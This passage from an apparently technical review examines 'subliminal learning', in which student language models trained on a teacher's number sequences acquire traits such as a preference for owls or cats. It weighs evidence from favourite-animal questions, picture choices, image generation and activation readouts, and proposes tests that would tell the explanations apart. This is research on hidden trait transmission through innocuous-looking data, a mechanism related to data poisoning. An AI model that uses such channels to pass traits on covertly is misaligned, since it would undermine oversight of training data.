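There is a reasonable case for keeping the fixed questions. Their wording varies enough to rule out some trivial explanations. One question is "Which single animal speaks to your soul?", so a student that had only learned to put "owl" after "favorite animal" would not do well on the whole set. Several groups also use the same fifty questions, which makes their results easier to compare.

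Favourite-animal questions are also quick to score, because the answers are short and require no human readers or judge model. Nief and colleagues could generate a dataset, train a student and test it in just under an hour on one GPU, and they ran about 10,000 such experiments. With a slower test, they could hardly have covered so many combinations of animal, LoRA rank and system prompt.

The studies share questions, but their results are only partly comparable. Feng and colleagues sample answers with Qwen's default settings, which discard the least likely tokens. An animal with a probability of 1% may therefore never appear, although it would appear in about 1% of answers in a study without that cut-off. Feng and colleagues also measure the animal's probability directly, after eight openings such as "My favorite animal is the". This can detect a preference before the student names the animal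 in its sampled answers, but it makes the test depend even more directly on the score of a single word.

One of Magistrali and colleagues' experiments suggests that the fifty wordings don't amount to fifty tests. In their main setup, the teacher is a judge, a model with a prompt about loving an animal. A neutral student writes number lists, the judge chooses between them, and the researchers train the student to favour the chosen lists over the rejected ones. As a check, they also train students on the reversed choices, which should reduce the preference for the judge's animal.

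With a judge that loved cats and wrote out its choices, students trained on those choices preferred cats more than the control did on 82% of the questions. Students trained on the reversed choices did so on all fifty. The paper gives the second figure as 100% with an error of zero, which is what the formula for fifty independent trials produces when every trial agrees:

√(p(1 − p) / 50)

The transfer should have gone in the opposite direction, so the fifty results can't be independent confirmations that the judge's preference was transmitted. Something about the training probably shifted the student's answers as a whole, and each question measured that same shift.

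Once a student has named the owl more often on one question, both readings predict that it will do so on the next, so the later questions should barely change the odds. Treating each of fifty rises as a separate result, with the earlier ratio of 1.125, would wrongly give combined odds of about 360 to 1 in favour of the concept reading. Asking in fifty ways gives a more reliable estimate of how often the student names owls, but little more evidence about why it does so.

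More wordings would help if some asked questions for which the two readings predict different answers, such as which animal the student would least like to meet, own or be. Each answer would be no harder to collect than an answer to the existing questions.

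## Evidence from free answers, other tasks and internal activations

A student that had acquired something like a preference for owls should also show it when it isn't asked to name an animal. The preference might appear in a longer answer, in a choice between pictures or in the student's hidden states. Researchers have run a few such tests on students trained on numbers, but far less often than they have asked about favourite animals.

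### What comes before the name

Nief and colleagues mention a reply that seems to do more than name an animal: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" But each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it. Once it has written "Cats", it may well go on to mention purring or whiskers, even without any training on numbers, because text about cats often does.

Comparing the student with the untrained model token by token shows where the evidence lies. For a reply with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

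log [P_student(reply) / P_untrained(reply)] = Σₜ log [p_student(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p_untrained(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

where every probability also depends on the question. Suppose the reply is "Cats! I love how they purr", and training raised the probability of starting with "Cats" from 10% to 40% but changed nothing after that (the figures are made up). The first term is then log 4 and all the others are zero. The affectionate sentence adds no evidence, because the untrained model would have been just as likely to write it after "Cats".

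In "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" the pun comes before the animal's name. If the student started with the pun 2% of the time and the untrained model 0.1%, the pun's log-ratio term would be log 20. The word "Cats" would add almost nothing, since nearly any model would mention cats after such a pun. A higher score for "cat" alone wouldn't make the pun more likely, so this kind of opening favours the concept reading, but only weakly, because the output rows for "cat" and "purr" may overlap. Nief and colleagues also give the reply only as an illustration and don't report how often students or controls produced similar ones.

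Experimenters may be counting more replies like this as invalid. Van der Weijden and colleagues used a single category for all unusable replies, which included any preference that a student expressed outside the requested format along with every other kind of malformed reply, so the category's size doesn't show how often students expressed preferences this way.

Feng and colleagues came closer to a free-text test by counting how often students mentioned their teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests. This shows that the preference can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask about favourites, but the measure still depends on the animal's name. For other traits, some evidence doesn't depend on a name. For example, Blank and colleagues' haiku student wrote poems about gardens and rivers.

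There seems to be no published test of whether number-trained students express an animal preference in stories, translations or descriptions that leave out the animal's name. Synonyms have also received little attention. Hu and colleagues combine them with the name in one score, so we can't tell whether the synonyms themselves became more common.

### Whether the name becomes likelier everywhere

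If training only raised the score of "owl", the word should become more likely in every context. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested this in Pythia-160M with arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal's name would make no sense. The probability of the animal's name rose much more on prompts about preferences than on these unrelated prompts.

This seems to contradict the token reading, but the comparison uses probabilities, and the same increase in log-odds raises a probability much less when it starts very low. Comparing log-odds would show whether the effect was weaker on the unrelated prompts.

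Asking about hated animals is a better test, because an animal's name fits the question. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images. Some teachers had a prompt about loving cats and others about hating them, and each wrote 100,000 lists of two-digit numbers. The table shows how often students then gave a cat as their answer.

| Model | Asked which animal it loves | Asked which animal it hates |
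|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8% | 0% |
| Students of cat-loving teachers | 42% | 0% |
| Students of cat-hating teachers | 39% | 20% |

The middle row looks like a real liking for cats, but token entanglement can also explain it. The rise from 8% to 42% multiplies the odds by about 8. If the untrained model named a cat as its hated animal once in 2,000 answers, the same increase in odds would raise that to about once in 250. Each student was sampled 250 times, so it would give about one such answer, which would still round to 0%.

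The last row counts against the idea that students absorb the teacher's instruction. Students of cat-hating teachers were about as likely as students of cat-loving teachers to name a cat as an animal they love. The 20% in the other column comes almost entirely from one of three students, which named a cat in 60% of its answers, while the other two did so in less than 1%. Most of these students seem to have picked up the topic of cats but not the hatred.

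The teacher's attitude made more difference for the colour crimson than for owls. Students of crimson-loving teachers named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of crimson-hating teachers. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%. Students of the hating teachers still gave both words a higher log probability than the untrained model did. A change to one word's score could explain these differences only if the hating prompts shifted that score much less than the loving prompts did.

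### Choosing between pictures

Researchers can use pictures to test a preference without naming the animal. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on 2,000 pairs of animal photographs, with questions such as "Which image would you use as a logo?" The teacher learned to answer with the letter of the picture showing its target animal. They trained a control teacher on the same pairs and questions to choose the target only half the time.

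Both teachers were then given pictures of coloured shapes and had to count the shapes and write eight two-digit numbers from a range that depended on the count, such as 25 to 49 for three or four shapes. Hatami and colleagues kept a picture only if both teachers counted correctly and followed the format. Each student trained on 8,000 of these pictures, paired with one teacher's numbers. The two students' data therefore differed only in which valid numbers the teachers had picked. In one experiment with a lion teacher, the two teachers wrote the same number in about 69% of positions.

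Hatami and colleagues tested the students by showing them panels of six photographs, one of each animal, and asking a similar question. The students answered with a letter from A to F. Each animal appeared equally often at each letter across the 1,200 panels, so a student choosing at random would pick the target 16.7% of the time.

The largest effect was for pandas in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, when the teachers always chose the most likely next token. The control student chose the panda in 30.50% of panels, and the panda teacher's student chose it in 40.42%. The difference was 9.92 points, with a 95% interval of 7.83 to 12.08. A supplementary table gives 31.67% and 41.58% for what appears to be the same condition, with the same difference.

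This was the largest effect among 48 combinations of model, animal and decoding method, so it probably overstates what a typical student acquires. The panda effect fell to 1.58 points when the teachers sampled their numbers instead, but the dolphin effect in the 7-billion-parameter model was larger with sampling (6.00 points) than without (3.25). The interval seems to cover only variation between test panels, not variation between repeated training runs of the students.

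Even so, this result is harder to explain than a favourite-animal answer if training only raised the score of one output token. The panda's letter changed from panel to panel, so a higher score for "C" wouldn't consistently favour the panda. The word "panda" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, unlike "cat" in Magistrali and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. The students must have acquired something that affects how they respond to pictures of pandas. The ability to recognise animals doesn't explain the difference, since both students could identify a named animal almost perfectly in Hatami and colleagues' tests.

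The teacher's training limits what we can infer from this about the owl experiment. Hatami and colleagues trained the teacher to choose pictures, not to name or love an animal, so its numbers may carry something that an owl prompt doesn't produce. The model may also represent the word "panda" and a picture of a panda in similar directions, so shifting the student towards the word could help it select the matching picture.

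### The words of an explanation

Hatami and colleagues also asked the panda teacher and the two students to explain their choices. They removed animal names and letters from the explanations and compared each student's remaining content words with the teacher's. They used an F1 score, which runs from 0 for no shared words to 100 for a complete match. Across all panels, the control student scored 4.92 and the panda teacher's student scored 8.14.

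Part of this difference could come from the choices. A choice shapes the explanation that follows it, just as "Cats" shapes the rest of a reply, so a student that picks the panda more often will tend to sound more like a teacher that always picks it. To remove this effect, Hatami and colleagues looked separately at the 334 panels where the teacher and both students chose the same picture. The difference was larger in these panels, with scores of 8.82 and 14.45. The panda teacher's student was closer to the teacher in 168 of them, the control student was closer in 71, and the two tied in 95.

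The teacher almost always chose the panda, so nearly all of these 334 explanations must be about pandas. Both students were explaining the same choice, but one used more of the teacher's words. This is the best evidence so far that students can pick up something in free text beyond an animal's name, though it comes from a teacher with a trained visual preference.

The scores don't show which words the student picked up. If they were words related to pandas, such as "bamboo" or "black", making "panda" more likely could have made them more likely too. If they were unrelated to pandas, the student may have acquired some of the teacher's general writing style.

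Hatami and colleagues' own explanation allows for both. They split the student's weight change into a part along the teacher's change Δθ, with size α, and a remainder r. For a small update, the change in the student's logits in any context c is approximately

Δz(c) ≈ α J(c) Δθ + J(c) r

where J(c) describes how the logits in that context respond to the weights. The first part points the same way as the teacher's own change in that context. A student that moves even slightly towards the teacher can therefore become more like it in explanations as well as choices. This argument predicts that the effect will spread, but it doesn't say whether the spread follows a concept.

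### A student inside an image generator

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* tested students of prompted teachers on a different task. Qwen-Image, which generates images from text prompts, uses Qwen3-VL-8B to process those prompts. The experimenters replaced Qwen3-VL-8B with a student trained on number sequences and left the rest of the image generator unchanged. The generator receives only the student's hidden states at the prompt's tokens, so the student generates no text and its output scores are not used.

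The prompts didn't name a specific animal. With an owl student, the share of pictures showing an owl rose by 7.9 percentage points for "A creature of the night." With a cat student, the share showing a cat rose by 8.9 points for "My favorite cute creature." With a tiger student, the share showing a tiger rose by 4.2 points for "A predator." The estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 2.1 to 15.2 points for the owl, and the prompts differ by animal, so the results don't show which preference transferred best.

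These results count against the narrowest form of the token reading, in which the change matters only when the model scores possible next words. But they don't rule out a shift in the hidden states along the output row for "cat". The generator has learned to draw what the hidden states represent, so such a shift might make it draw a cat.

The pictures also don't suggest that the students liked cats. Students of cat-loving teachers raised the share of cat pictures by 16.5 points on prompts about a loved animal and by 25.2 points on prompts such as "The animal I hate the most." For students of cat-hating teachers, the rises were 7.8 and 15.1 points. If the generator takes account of whether a prompt expresses love or hate, a student that liked cats should have made them less common in pictures of a hated animal. The pictures apparently reflect the topic of cats, more strongly when the teacher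 loved cats than when it hated them.

### Reading "cat" from a student's activations

Researchers can also look for the trait in the student's hidden states instead of in what it writes or draws. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined a Qwen2.5-7B student that Cloud and colleagues had trained on a cat teacher's numbers. They ran the student and the untrained model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the training data. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the untrained model's middle-layer hidden state from the student's and averaged the differences.

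To interpret this average, they used Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a model as it processes a simple prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. The ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". However, formatting symbols ranked above "cat", which had a low probability, so the readout was not clear-cut.

Adding a scaled-up version of the difference to the student's hidden states had a more obvious effect. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the student began to write about "a cozy cat coffee". Minder and colleagues then gave the readouts and samples of steered text to an agent built on GPT-5. The agent identified the preference for cats without querying the student further.

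This shows that the student's hidden states contain a trace of cats even on text unrelated to animals or numbers, but not what that trace represents. A vector that only promoted the word "cat" might also produce "kitty" and "tiger" in Patchscope, since related words tend to have similar output rows. The steering result is limited too, because Minder and colleagues used the greatest strength at which the text remained coherent, and the student's own shift is weaker. They tested whether removing such a difference affects predictions in models trained on false facts, but not in the cat student.

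The results may also depend on how the vector is read. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compared it directly with the output rows and found mostly unrelated tokens for Gemma and Llama students of prompted teachers. Patchscope first passes the vector through the later layers, which may reveal meanings that a direct comparison misses.

In that paper, Hadley and Gultepe also examined the untrained model as it read the number lists. Its activations contained no detectable trace of the animal. But when the lists came from steered teachers, the gradients, which show how training would change the hidden states, correlated with the teacher's vector. With prompted teachers, neither the activations nor the gradients revealed the animal. Failing to find the trait in activations is therefore weak evidence that nothing was transmitted.

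### When a readable trait has no effect

Conversely, researchers can clearly read a trait in a student's internal activations even when it has no visible effect on the student's answers. Blank and colleagues had already found that students can learn a teacher's vector without showing its trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports a clearer example in Phi-3-medium. Students acquired their teacher's bias towards particular answer letters in seven of the eight models tested. Phi-3-medium had a clean internal representation of the bias, and the experimenters could control it by steering, but the bias didn't show in the letters that the student chose.

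A toy case with two answers shows how this could happen. The score gap between answers A and B depends on the final hidden state through the difference between their output rows. If training shifts the hidden state by s units along a direction d, the gap changes by

s (u_A − u_B) · d

When d is at right angles to the difference between the rows, the product is zero and the choice stays the same however large s becomes. A researcher could still easily find the shift by measuring the hidden state along d. But steering at that point would also have no effect, so this can't be the whole explanation for Phi-3-medium.

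The shift could instead be too small to change the model's most likely answer. Suppose B leads A by 4 logits, so that A has a probability of 1.8%, and training narrows the gap by 1 logit. The probability of A rises to only 4.7%, and a model that always gives its most likely answer still chooses B. Steering at five times the trained strength would raise A to about 73%. In this example, the representation is readable and controllable even though it doesn't change the answer at its trained strength.

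A later stage of the system may also fail to use the information. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* measured how far students' representations of 160 unrelated images had moved towards images of the trait. A shift of 100% would equal the average distance from images of comparable things, such as other animals, to images of the trait. The shift averaged 5.4% for animal and colour students and 23.8% for students whose teachers loved a pattern, such as stripes or polka dots. But when the experimenters used those students in the image generator, patterns became 1.6 points less common in its pictures, and colours hardly changed.

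The paper attributes this to how the generator uses its prompt. Adding the same vector at every token can change the animal in a picture, which depends on the whole prompt, but not the colour of a dress, which depends mainly on the hidden state at the word "dress". The trait was still in the student, and the paper's weight lens, which compares LoRA updates with word directions, identified it for nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in the pictures.

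A readout therefore shows that information is available, but not that the student uses it to answer. To test whether the student uses it, researchers need to remove the direction from the trained student, as Blank and colleagues did, and check which answers change.

### Tests that would separate the readings

The results for cat-hating teachers suggest splitting the concept reading in two, because a student could pick up owls as a topic without liking them. The table gives predictions for an owl student compared with a control student trained on neutral numbers. The first column of predictions assumes training raised only the score of the owl's name.

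| Test | Only the name's score rose | Student acquired the topic | Student acquired a liking | Ambiguous outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block "owl" in every spelling, then ask for a favourite | Other animals keep their relative shares | Related animals gain | Related animals or owl-like descriptions gain | "Hawk" gains slightly |
| Ask for a description of a favourite animal without its name | No change | More owl features | More owl features | Only single words such as "nocturnal" gain |
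| Ask for a story and score the text before any animal's name | No change | More owl-related details | More details, in a favourable light | More night scenes, but no other owl details |
| Ask for a favourite in another language | No change if the spelling differs | Translated name gains | Translated name gains | Translated name gains slightly |
| Ask for the least favourite animal | Owl gains | Owl gains | Owl loses | Both students stay near 0% |
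| Ask for a choice between unlabelled pictures | No change | Owl gains for liked and disliked pictures | Owl gains for liked and loses for disliked pictures | Owl gains, but nobody asks about dislikes |

The question about the least favourite animal works only if the untrained model's answers include the owl often enough for that rate to fall. Experimenters could offer a short list of animals or compare log probabilities instead of sampled answers.

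Blocking the name gives the most exact prediction. If training changed only the logit of "owl", the relative probabilities of all other tokens would stay the same:

p_student(v) / [1 − p_student(owl)] = p_untrained(v) / [1 − p_untrained(owl)]

for every other token v. The block would have to cover capitalized and plural forms, as well as pieces of words that could begin the name. There seems to be no published test of this kind on number-trained students. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* removed animals' names from the training loss, which changes what the student learns. Blocking a name after training would only change what an existing student can write.

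A violation of the formula wouldn't prove that the student had acquired a concept. The standard recipe changes the hidden state and leaves the output rows fixed, so a push towards one word can also raise the logits of words with similar rows. Suppose training pushed the hidden state along the row for "owl" far enough to raise its logit by 3. If the row for "hawk" had the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.4 to it, the logit for "hawk" would rise by 1.2. This would make "hawk" about 3.3 times as likely relative to an animal whose row had no overlap with the one for "owl". Translations of "owl" and words such as "nocturnal" could gain in the same way.

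Experimenters could measure this spread with a second control. They could add a vector along the output row for "owl" at the last layer of the untrained model, and adjust its strength until the model names the owl as often as the student does. Both models would then answer the same requests for stories, descriptions and translations. If the student wrote about night hunting or silent flight more often than the control before either had named an animal, a higher score for "owl" and its neighbouring words would not fully explain the difference.
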